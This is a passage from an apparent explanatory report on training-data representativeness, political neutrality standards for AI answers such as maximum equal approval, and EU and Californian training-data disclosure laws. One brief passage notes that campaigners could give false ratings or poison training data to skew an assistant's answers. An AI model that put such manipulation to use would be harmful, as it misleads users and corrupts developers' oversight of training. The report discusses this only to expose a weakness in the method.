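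Biber's own definition emphasises coverage. *Representativeness, balance and sampling*, a teaching unit from Lancaster University, quotes him as saying that a sample is representative to the extent that it "includes the full range of variability in a population". However, a stratified corpus misstates how common each kind of text is. This is acceptable for linguists because they can report results for judgments and conversation separately. If they know the true shares, they can also weight the results to get an overall average.

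### Writers, words or readers

Proportional sampling sounds like the neutral choice, but it requires a unit to count. Suppose a country has only two kinds of writing, newspapers and online forums:

| Unit | Newspapers | Forums | Newspapers' share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Words | 1 million | 9 million | 10 |
| Readers | 1 million | 100,000 | 91 |

All three shares are correct, and none is the single right measure of newspapers' share of the country's writing. Another measure is the share of words people read. If every newspaper reader reads all the newspapers and every forum reader reads all the forums, newspapers supply 1 trillion of the 1.9 trillion words read, or 53 per cent.

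The unit used to weight sources can decide which side has a majority. Suppose 70 per cent of what newspapers print about a new tax supports it, as does 30 per cent of what forum users write. Combined support is then 30 per cent when weighted by writers, 34 per cent by words and 66 per cent by readers. A developer who used every page once would train a model on the mix with 34 per cent support, because the training loss averages over tokens. That averaging is no reason to think that people who write more should count for more.

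The BNC's designers could not solve this problem by calculation. They used prizes, sales and library loans to shift the corpus towards widely read texts, and caps and random draws to limit that shift.

### Can any corpus be representative?

By the early 2000s, many linguists were using text from the web, and colleagues objected that it was not representative. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette (2003), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Web as Corpus*, replied by asking what it should be representative of. A newspaper article has roughly one writer and several hundred thousand readers, so does it count once or several hundred thousand times? Does muttering under one's breath count as speech, or half-noticing a roadside advertisement as reading? If newspapers adapt and print a Reuters report, is each version a new piece of writing? Developers answer this last question, usually without putting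 it this way, when they set deduplication rules.

They concluded that the web "is not representative of anything else", and that other corpora aren't either, "in any well-understood sense". The BNC contains cake recipes but no car manuals, and they call this kind of selection arbitrary. People had accepted "Brown" or "the BNC" as labels for a type of text and stopped asking what was in it. On this view, people consider the web unusually unrepresentative partly because it lacks a respectable name.

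This is a strong argument against calling any corpus representative of English in general, but a weaker one against narrower claims. Francis and Kucera could have made errors about American prose of 1961 that someone could discover, for example by drawing another sample from different libraries.

Geoffrey Leech, who worked on both the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus and the BNC, proposed in 1991 that a corpus is representative if findings from it hold for the whole variety of language it is meant to represent. Nobody can confirm that from the corpus alone. Leech (2007) subtitled *New resources, or just better old ones?* "The Holy Grail of representativeness", which suggests a goal that people seek but do not reach. He later gave a lecture on the BNC called "Both a Triumph and a Failure", according to a Japanese blog post, hellog's *BNC の強みと弱み* (2012). The triumphs included its wide use and its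 being the first corpus of its size that many people could obtain. John Sinclair (2004), another corpus builder, thought representativeness was an "unsteady" notion but unavoidable, since designers have to choose texts on some basis.

In *Corpus Representativeness*, Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) propose treating representativeness as a matter of degree that depends on the research goal. They distinguish between considerations of domain, meaning which texts could belong in the corpus, and distribution, meaning how many texts the corpus needs, given how much the feature under study varies from text to text.

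A few texts are enough to estimate how often "the" occurs. It makes up around seven in every hundred words of written English, and Kilgarriff and Grefenstette show that counting it gives a tolerable estimate of a document's length (1,200 words for the Declaration of Independence, which has about 1,500). Estimating the frequency of "gall bladder" takes many more texts, because most documents never mention it and a few mention it constantly. In a review of Egbert, Biber and Gray's *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora*, Mark Davies (2023) reports that "gall bladder" is among the 35 most frequent pairs of nouns in the BNC's academic section, and that many such medical terms come from a handful of texts. Political opinions are probably spread unevenly across documents too, so a corpus would need many texts to represent them.

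*Corpus Design and Representativeness in Practice* (Egbert, Biber and colleagues, 2022) separates the full domain from the part of it that a designer can draw on. For much of the Brown Corpus, the full domain was American prose of 1961, and the usable part was the holdings of two libraries in Providence. We therefore need to check both how well the holdings represent the domain and how well the 500 samples represent the holdings. Random selection helps only with the second. The first is harder to measure on the web because nobody has a list of all pages.

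Few designers seem to have checked either gap. Egbert, Biber and Gray surveyed thirty corpora and found none whose representativeness anyone had tested empirically. They especially criticized Davies's billion-word corpus of American English, which comes almost entirely from professionals, although most Americans never write or speak professionally. Davies answers that he claimed only "balance" for it. He also asks how far a designer should go in matching what people read, since most people read more billboards in a month than poetry, and more restaurant menus than westerns. He argues that in a billion-word corpus, menus would be too small a category to compare with the others.

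Corpus designers can make mistakes even when they copy the proportions of an existing corpus. Davies says that about half of his historical corpus is fiction because half of the Brown family of corpora is, but in the Brown manual's table, fiction and humour make up 126 of the 500 samples, about a quarter.

### What developers could borrow

The BNC designers' most useful decision was to publish their targets and the reasons for them. Anyone who thinks 25 per cent is too much fiction can see who chose that figure and why, and can build a corpus with less. OpenAI also set the weights of GPT-3's sources by hand, but gave readers little basis for disputing them. Linguists don't always document their choices either. *Recent trends in corpus design and reporting* finds that even the builders of new corpora often fail to report their sampling methods or how many texts they have.

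The sampling itself is much harder to transfer to pretraining data. The Allen Institute wanted about 6 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, roughly 60,000 times the size of the BNC if each token counts as a word. Making speech 10 per cent of the total, as in the BNC, would take 600 billion words. If each volunteer recorded as much conversation as the BNC's did on average, the institute would need about 17 million volunteers. A developer can repeat or up-weight scarce text, but this does not add any speakers.

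As collections of text grew, researchers also became less concerned with balance. The BNC has fewer than fifty examples of most English words, which is too few for firm conclusions, and Kilgarriff and Grefenstette report that models built from very large, messy collections beat those built from smaller, cleaner ones. They quote a 1999 textbook that advises developers of statistical language software to use all the text available, because more data usually helps more than balance does. Most developers of large models have since gone back to selecting text, though seldom to represent a population.

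Linguists want to describe a language, so *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora* judges a corpus by whether it supports accurate generalisations about its domain. Developers judge a corpus by benchmark scores because they want a capable model. Selecting text by those scores brought extra science and software into Olmo 3's web text, which would be an error in a description of the web but was an improvement for a model that has to write code.

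The difference matters particularly for stratified designs, because a linguist can analyze newspapers and forums separately, while a developer trains one model on the whole mix. Since the model's predictions depend on context, the proportions should matter most when a prompt doesn't indicate a type of text, as with a bare question about taxes. The weights a designer chose for coverage would then affect the answer as if they were the population's actual proportions.

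Linguists still build most of the recent corpora designed this way. *The Written British National Corpus 2014* (2021) describes a successor to the written BNC, part of a project to build a comparable 100-million-word corpus of present-day British English. Davies complains that the successor no longer has separate categories for letters, essays, advertisements and administrative documents. If he is right, researchers cannot use the two corpora to study how British letters changed between the two periods.

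A developer could more easily use a designed sample to check a pretraining corpus than to train a model. The BNC's team did something like this on a small scale when it drew half of its books at random and used them to check the categories by which it chose the other half. A million words drawn from a named population, with the unit of counting stated, would be enough to show roughly how much a pretraining corpus differs from that population in its mix of text types. Measuring how much it differs in opinions would take a larger sample, as the ten editorials show, and whether a model should copy even a correct sample of opinions is a separate question.

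## Maximum equal approval: copying the spread of opinion or treating sides fairly

Suppose a developer built a corpus whose opinions matched a country's exactly, and that 60 per cent of people there favour raising the retirement age and 40 per cent oppose it. A model trained on this corpus would learn to give the two views probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The model would be representative, but people who asked it about the retirement age could still reasonably complain about its answers.

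If the program samples from those probabilities, it mirrors the population, giving 60 per cent of users an argument for raising the age and 40 per cent an argument against, whatever their own views. Someone who asks twice has a 48 per cent chance of getting opposite answers. If the program always picks the most likely answer, every user gets the majority's argument. An impartial assistant would set out both cases and hold them to the same standard of evidence. It would give the same answer if the split were reversed.

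Now suppose 40 per cent of people wrongly believe that the retirement age is already 70. The sampling program gives 40 per cent of users that wrong answer. The program that picks the most likely answer gets it right, but only because most people do. If 60 per cent of people were mistaken, it would give every user the wrong answer. An impartial assistant applies the same standard to both claims by checking them against the law, then says which one is correct.

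Views held by small minorities are harder to treat fairly. If 2 per cent of people want to abolish state pensions, the sampling program argues for abolition to one user in fifty and never mentions it to the rest, while the program that picks the most likely answer never mentions it at all. An impartial assistant can't dismiss a view just because it is rare, but it can't include every view, so it needs a rule for which ones to cover.

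### Distributional pluralism

The sampling program meets a standard that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call distributional pluralism. A model meets it if it is as likely to give each answer as the members of a chosen population are. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is a question, y is an answer and g is the chosen group. The left side is the model's probability of giving the answer, and the right side is how often people in the group give it. Researchers must estimate the right side, so the target is uncertain. A random poll of 1,000 people that found 60 per cent support would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

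Sorensen and colleagues recommend this standard for simulating a population, testing a survey before giving it to people, or studying the internet as a cultural artefact. They suggest that more pretraining on text from the target population should help a model meet the standard, since the training loss rewards matching frequencies. But they don't present the result as neutral. The model gives common opinions more often even if they are harmful, and somebody has to choose the population. They ask which population that would be for a general product such as ChatGPT. For many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people give each answer.

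Sorensen and colleagues also define Overton pluralism, which is closer to impartiality. It requires a model to present every reasonable answer to a question that has no established correct one. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", so a popular belief can qualify without evidence. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. They acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. An assistant could then describe the view of the 2 per cent without making it look common.

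### How maximum equal approval works

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a way to measure whether an answer is fair. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, published the proposal. Stray first rejects two simpler ideas of neutrality. A model that never changed anyone's mind would have to withhold good arguments, and a model that stuck to true facts could still mislead people through its choice of facts.

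Stray's own idea comes from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute so that all the major participants agree the article presents their views accurately. For a controversial question, researchers would collect many answers and ask people on each side whether each answer includes a fair account of their view. The assistant should then give the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which Stray calls maximum equal approval. Surveying people about every question is impractical, so Stray suggests training a model to predict their judgements and using it to fine-tune the assistant.

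The table gives invented approval rates for five answers about the retirement age. The last column gives the overall rate when every person counts equally in a population split 60 to 40.

| Answer | Supporters who approve (%) | Opponents who approve (%) | Everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for raising the age | 90 | 25 | 64 |
| Argues against | 20 | 88 | 47 |
| Sets out both cases | 62 | 60 | 61 |
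| Sets out both cases but dwells on the costs | 50 | 70 | 58 |
| Declines to answer | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Both sides approve equally of declining to answer, but both prefer the answer that sets out both cases. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore first discard any answer if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. In the table, that is the third answer, with a gap of 2 points.

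An assistant that tried to please as many people as possible would argue for raising the age. If supporters made up 98 per cent of the population, 89 per cent of people would approve of that argument. Maximum equal approval would still pick the third answer, because it gives each side the same weight regardless of its size.

Choosing the answer with the smallest gap can give odd results when there are few answers. Suppose one answer gets 52 per cent approval from one side and 50 from the other, while a second gets 51 and 70. The first has the smaller gap, but the second pleases one side far more and the other only one point less. A version of the rule that maximises approval on the less satisfied side would select the second. Stray and colleagues found that the choice between such versions made little difference in their data.

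### The test on 20 American issues

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated, and collected eight answers to each. Five were ordinary answers from five different assistants. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, which were one answer for each side and a third that gave each side a short paragraph.

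Participants gave their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The ratings ran from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval). The table shows the average ratings over all 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
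| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two-paragraph answer was best under the rule on 60 per cent of the issues, and one of the ordinary answers was best on the rest. Grok's ordinary answers were about equally popular with both sides, but both sides preferred the two-paragraph answers, which a test for political lean alone would not have shown.

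The result is encouraging, since people lost little approval when they got both sides instead of only their own. But the scores are average ratings, not percentages of people. A rating of 0.5 is the middle of the scale and 0.75 means "agree", so an average of 0.68 is mild approval. The averages also hide harder cases. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the two-paragraph answer than for the conservative one. One participant disliked an even-handed answer because "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

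The main results are based on agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", whereas Stray's original question was whether the answer fairly represents a person's view. Ratings on the two kinds of question were closely related but not identical. Agreement that an answer was fair fell by 2 per cent or less when the answer covered both sides. People can think an answer is fair and still prefer one that agrees with them, so how much impartiality appears to lower ratings depends on which question they are asked.

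### Who counts as a side

For each issue, Stray and colleagues used a survey question with two positions. Real disputes often have more, and Stray suspects that a survey can handle only three to five groups. The 2026 paper suggests choosing the groups with a clustering method. If there are k sides, the method guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With five sides, a group needs 20 per cent of the population to be guaranteed a place, and the people who want to abolish pensions would be guaranteed one only if there were fifty sides. With two sides, even the 40 per cent who oppose raising the retirement age have no guarantee.

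Every group that qualifies as a side has the same weight, whatever its size, and a group that narrowly fails to qualify has none. Groups therefore have reason to dispute where the boundaries are drawn. Suppose a quarter of the opponents in the first table are hardliners, and 15 per cent of them approve of the answer that sets out both cases, compared with 75 per cent of the other opponents. This gives the 60 per cent overall approval in the table. If the hardliners become a separate side, the least satisfied side's approval drops to 15 per cent, and the rule will favour an answer that suits them better.

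A side can also cheat by giving false ratings. If enough opponents pretend to dislike the answer that sets out both cases, so that their approval drops from 60 to 30 per cent, the rule will pick the answer that dwells on the costs. Participants in the study had no reason to do this, but members of a campaign would have one if they knew that their ratings trained a popular assistant. Stray points out that someone could also poison the training data to make a view look more widely held than it is.

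Stray doesn't want to exclude groups for bad arguments or repugnant views. The proposal rests on people's equal dignity, not on the idea that their opinions are equally good. Stray also argues that factions shut out of democratic politics may turn against it. The 2026 paper makes an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence. Neither paper offers a way to detect dishonest ratings.

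### Approval and truth

Maximum equal approval is least convincing on questions of fact. In the earlier example, 40 per cent think the retirement age is already 70. Suppose a plain correction gets 90 per cent approval from those who know the law and 15 per cent from those who don't, while an answer that calls the current age disputed gets 45 and 50 per cent respectively. The rule selects the second answer, even though it is false.

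Stray and colleagues hope that people will punish misleading arguments from the other side, which would make answers more accurate. In this example, people who know the law do punish the false answer, which loses half their approval, but it still wins. The study can't show how often this would happen because it covered only questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions. The researchers accept that facts and values are hard to separate, and leave the effect on accuracy for later work.

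Stray thinks the way an assistant handles fringe beliefs should depend on who is asking. It needn't hedge about the shape of the earth in most conversations, but it should include the best arguments for a flat earth when it talks to someone who believes in one. This is polite, and may even be the best way to change that person's mind. But it fits awkwardly with Stray's view that everyone should get the same answer about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Models give different answers to that question in Armenian and in Azerbaijani.

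### The American purchasing standard

The United States government has its own definition of neutrality for the language models it buys. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into their outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

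The rule for developers depends on intention, so a developer does not break it if a model picks up a leaning from web text by accident. A developer who notices the leaning and corrects it has made a deliberate political choice, and might have to defend it. The rule therefore partly protects whatever leanings the data contains, much as the idea of a neutral base model does. Yet choosing a filter or a mix of sources is also deliberate, and the memo does not explain when such a choice becomes an ideological judgement.

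The memo requires agencies to ask for documents such as a usage policy and summaries of the model, system or data. Agencies may also ask about pretraining and bias test results. The memo doesn't set a score that a model must reach, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since softened the standard in its own contracts. The new clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers purchases in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The agency dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put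 accuracy and objectivity first and admit uncertainty. But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that lawyers such as Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation find hard to interpret, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

Contractors must also report any change that materially increases a model's bias. That makes the model's earlier behaviour the baseline, whatever its leaning was.

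The executive order still applies despite the softer clause. In a memo of 20 October 2026, the Pentagon reminded its buyers that they must comply with the White House directives and gave them template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Neither department requires a vendor to ask people of different political views whether the answers are fair. An assistant that gave everyone the majority view on the retirement age could meet the rule on intentions if nobody had meant it to do so, but it would do badly under maximum equal approval.

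### What each default assumes

A developer who wants a default for contested questions has at least four options. The table assumes that 60 per cent of people support raising the retirement age but only 30 per cent of the web text on the subject does.

| Default | Support the model learns or presents | What someone has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 30% | A view deserves weight in proportion to the text the crawler found |
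| Population-weighted | 60% | The right population, date and unit of counting are known, and common views deserve more weight |
| Equal weight per side | 50% | The list of sides is right, and each deserves as much text as the others |
| Equal approval | Both cases, with no fixed share | The list of sides is right, people rate honestly, and approval is a sign of fair treatment |

Using the raw crawl requires the fewest decisions from the developer, because the crawler's operators, website owners and governments have already made so many. Weighting text by population replaces those decisions with others about whom to count and how, which corpus linguists could not settle by calculation. Giving each side equal weight avoids counting people, but the developer still has to decide what the sides are, and may have to repeat a side's text many times if there is little of it.

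Unlike the others, equal approval is a standard for a model's answers rather than a way to build a corpus. A developer could apply it during fine-tuning, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. The data would still matter, since a model trained on few good arguments for a position may present it badly. Stray also expects the training data to represent some positions better than others.

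### Are all baselines arbitrary?

Lawyers have long argued about whether leaving things alone is neutral. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the United States Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that the Court had treated the existing distribution of wealth and rights as a natural and neutral starting point, so any law that changed it looked partisan. But the state's own rules of property and contract had helped to create that distribution.

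The same argument applies to a raw crawl. If Russian law has silenced one side of a debate, a developer who leaves the text alone keeps the effect of that law in the training data. Leaving the text alone therefore needs a reason, as changing it does, though this doesn't prove that changing it would be better.

A puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889 shows that giving every possibility equal weight does not avoid the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

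- If both ends of the line are equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, the probability is 1/3. Put a corner of the triangle at one end, and the line is long enough only if its other end lands on the opposite third of the circle.
- If the line's distance from the centre is equally likely to be anything up to the radius, the probability is 1/2, because the line has to pass within half a radius of the centre.
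- If the line's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall in an inner circle with a quarter of the area.

All three methods treat the possibilities equally, but they define the possibilities differently. Political questions have the same problem. Equal weight gives raising the retirement age 50 per cent if the sides are "raise it" and "don't raise it", but 33 per cent if they are "raise it", "keep it" and "lower it".

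A related objection is that treating unequal groups equally preserves the power of the stronger one. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule already helps minorities by giving them as much weight as majorities, that favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people disagree about which side is more powerful. They therefore begin with a "symmetry prior". That is a reasonable starting point, but Bertrand's puzzle shows that symmetry alone doesn't determine how to divide people into groups.

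Some defaults can still be better than others, because a stated purpose can rule out some ways of counting. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's puzzle has a definite answer, 1/2, if the method has to work equally well wherever the circle is and whatever its size, as it would for someone throwing long straws at the floor from far away. Similarly, a pollster who wants to simulate the public has good reason to choose distributional pluralism, but someone who wants a dispute explained has little use for an answer drawn at random from the public's opinions.

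*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that true neutrality is out of reach but that developers can approximate it. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* points out that even the political middle is a position, and borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. On this view, some defaults can be better than others even though none is free of values.

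One way to compare the two standards is to imagine defending each to the people who lose by it. A supporter of raising the retirement age who asks why the model mostly argues against it won't be satisfied to hear that the other side has more web pages. The larger side should win an election, but its size is a poor reason to leave out the smaller side's arguments. An answer that people on both sides were equally likely to find fair is easier to defend, because the supporter can check the survey and would have had the same protection in a smaller group. This defence won't satisfy people whose view didn't qualify as a side, or those who think the other side shouldn't be heard at all.

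## Disclosure laws in the European Union and California: documenting the data

People disadvantaged by a developer's choice of default can object only if they know what the developer did. For this reason, some researchers, and more recently some lawmakers, have asked developers to describe their data, whether or not it is neutral.

### Data statements and datasheets

In 2018 the linguist Emily Bender and the information scientist Batya Friedman proposed that every dataset for language technology come with a data statement. The compilers would explain why they chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts are in, who wrote or spoke them and for what audience, and who labelled them. Someone who builds a product on tweets by young Americans could then see that it might fail for older people or for English speakers in Nigeria.

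Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a broader form of documentation the same year in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the name from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a datasheet listing its characteristics and recommended uses. Their version is a set of questions for a dataset's makers about its purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and upkeep. The makers would say, for example, whether they kept the raw data as well as the cleaned version and, if the dataset is a sample, how they checked that it represents the larger set.

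A team that recruits volunteers, as the British National Corpus did for its conversations, can answer most of this. A developer can't describe the people who wrote billions of web pages, but it can describe its own decisions about those pages. Many developers skip even basic documentation when it is voluntary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of models on Hugging Face in which only 44.2 per cent had a model card, the usual short document about a model.

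### What the EU template requires

The EU's AI Act obliges anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The form for this is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training and has three parts:

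- general facts, such as the languages, the date of the newest data and the amount of text (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion)
- sources, including the names of large public datasets, the provider's own crawlers, the domains they took most from, and any models that generated synthetic text
- processing, which here means how the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content

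The list of domains could reveal a lot. A provider must name the top 10 per cent of the domains it crawled, ranked by amount of content, so one that crawled 500,000 domains would name 50,000. Small companies never have to name more than 1,000. But the rule covers only the provider's own crawling, so a provider that took all its web text from Common Crawl would have to name Common Crawl but not the individual domains.

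The Commission does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of their sources. Suppose two developers use the same two public datasets, A and B. In A, 70 per cent of the articles about a new tax support it, and in B, 30 per cent do. If one developer takes 90 per cent of its articles on the tax from A and the other takes 90 per cent from B, 66 per cent of the articles on the tax will support it in the first corpus and 34 per cent in the second. Both developers would still name the same datasets and could tick the same box for size.

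Providers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind that they used. For a provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. English Wikipedia is far smaller, so the provider could repeat it several times in training without having to name it.

The part on processing also leaves out most quality filters. Providers must describe how they remove illegal content, but the Commission expressly excludes selection meant to make the model more capable. A provider could use a filter that favours election reports over recipes without mentioning it. However, a provider that used only part of a large public dataset must give its general approach to choosing that part.

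The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duty in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and corrections, and to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from a law firm, confirms that a recent law postponing the rules for high-risk AI did not change the enforcement date. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

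### California's twelve topics

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, including systems released since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the twelve topics that a developer's summary must cover:

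1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. what the data does for the system
3. the number of data points, which can be an estimate
4. the kinds of data
5. whether the data includes material under copyright or other intellectual property rights
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
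10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The ninth topic in California's law goes further than the European form because it covers every kind of data cleaning and the reasons for it. But California doesn't require a description of the languages, a list of domains or the mix of data. The law also has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition to enforce it.

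Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets, is too vague, and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He considered the summaries probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely than political speech. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the courts have not decided whether it is constitutional.

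### Two published summaries

The two summaries below use the same European form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one of the strongest commercial models. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5, an open model. The table compares what a reader can learn from each.

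| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Common Crawl, no version; OpenAI's own crawler, no domain names | Named datasets with links, several of them made from Common Crawl; nothing about the institute's own crawlers |
| Filters | "Quality" and "safety" filtering, no details | A toxicity classifier and its training data; quality classifiers that the institute says it makes available |
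| Duplicates | One mention, no method | One mention for text, no method; links to datasets that have their own documentation |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage", no shares | 1,782 pairs of language and script, no shares |
| Opt-outs | Respects blocks on GPTBot; amount removed not given | Removed sites that had opted out by January 2025, including their older pages; amount removed not given |

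A reader could learn almost nothing from OpenAI's summary about whether GPT-6 Astra's data includes a particular newspaper. The form requires domain names, but OpenAI lists kinds of site instead, such as patent repositories and government resources. When asked for a yes or no on commercial licences, OpenAI adds a third box, "Other", and ticks that. It says its crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although the company did not exist until 2015. According to Popular AI, OpenAI says in its Californian summary that it began collecting data around 2018. The 2013 date may refer to old pages in someone else's archive, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

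The Swiss summary is much more useful because a reader can download the datasets it names. But the institute ticks the boxes for crawlers and synthetic data without giving details of either. It also used the January 2025 list of opt-outs for data that runs to April 2026, so the corpus probably still contains older pages from sites that first opted out in early 2026.

The institute says the amount of text in each language reflects "the natural frequency of web data". This again assumes a neutral baseline, but the frequencies come from FineWeb2, so they already reflect its makers' filters and deduplication and Common Crawl's choice of pages. The summary names the dataset, so readers can easily check the claim, but the word "natural" is misleading on its own.

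Blankvoort and colleagues grade summaries like these on 242 points and keep a public list of the results. In the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, Apertus 1.5 gets a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+. The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, which can differ from how much a reader learns about the data. For example, Bria, an image model, got an A for usefulness in January 2026, although its maker used only licensed data, for which the form requires little more than a ticked box.

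### What outsiders can do with the data itself

A full release lets people ask questions the developer never thought of. The Allen Institute published the data for Olmo 3, so Ceron and colleagues, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, could classify 473,837 documents from its main pretraining corpus by political leaning. Anyone who disagrees with where the researchers put the political centre can draw another sample and label it differently. Nobody can do this with GPT-6 Astra, whose summary contains no documents to sample and no political categories.

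An accurate summary of how a corpus was collected and filtered is useful even when the data is public. A public corpus can be hard to study because of its size. Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, for example, takes up about 4 terabytes. A sample of the finished corpus also can't show which pages a crawler never fetched.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits and unread documents

Developers mainly object that their data is a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

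That is a good reply for the summaries California requires, but it would be weaker for a law that required the mix. The Allen Institute trained many small models to find a good mix for Olmo 3, and a competitor could copy the result without doing that work. But a reader also needs the mix to work out which views are common in the corpus. A law could compromise by requiring developers to publish only the shares of languages and broad kinds of text, or to give the details to a regulator in confidence. The AI Office can already request documents that the public can't see.

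Disclosure also exposes developers to lawsuits, because naming a website may give its owner evidence for a copyright claim. The Commission intends this, since one purpose of the summaries is to help people enforce their rights. But it also gives developers a reason to be vague. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found no provider that had listed the specific websites it crawled. Reddit had sued Anthropic over alleged scraping of its users' comments, but the reviewers found nothing in Anthropic's summary about the domains it scraped. Unless the AI Office penalises evasive developers, honest ones could face more legal trouble than they do.

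Even honest summaries may be too coarse for an audit. Maynard, who collects the summaries in a dataset, notes that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only 3 billion parameters all fall into the same size range. Maynard thinks the summaries are most useful for comparing companies' sources and seeing which companies have published nothing. Such comparisons can show who licenses text or trains on users' conversations, but they can't recover the proportions that every provider leaves out.

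Most users will never open these summaries, and even people looking for them can have trouble finding them. In August 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab searched for the summaries and found some only by accident. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the documentation for its models. Most users don't need to read the summaries if a few researchers and journalists do and report what they find, but those readers need summaries specific enough to check.

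In the United States, a law that required more specific information about political balance would also be harder to defend. California defends its summaries as factual descriptions of a product, and the number of tokens from a named website fits that description. But the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents depends on where someone puts the political centre, so a company could more plausibly argue that the state was forcing it to express an opinion.

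### Whether disclosure has changed anything

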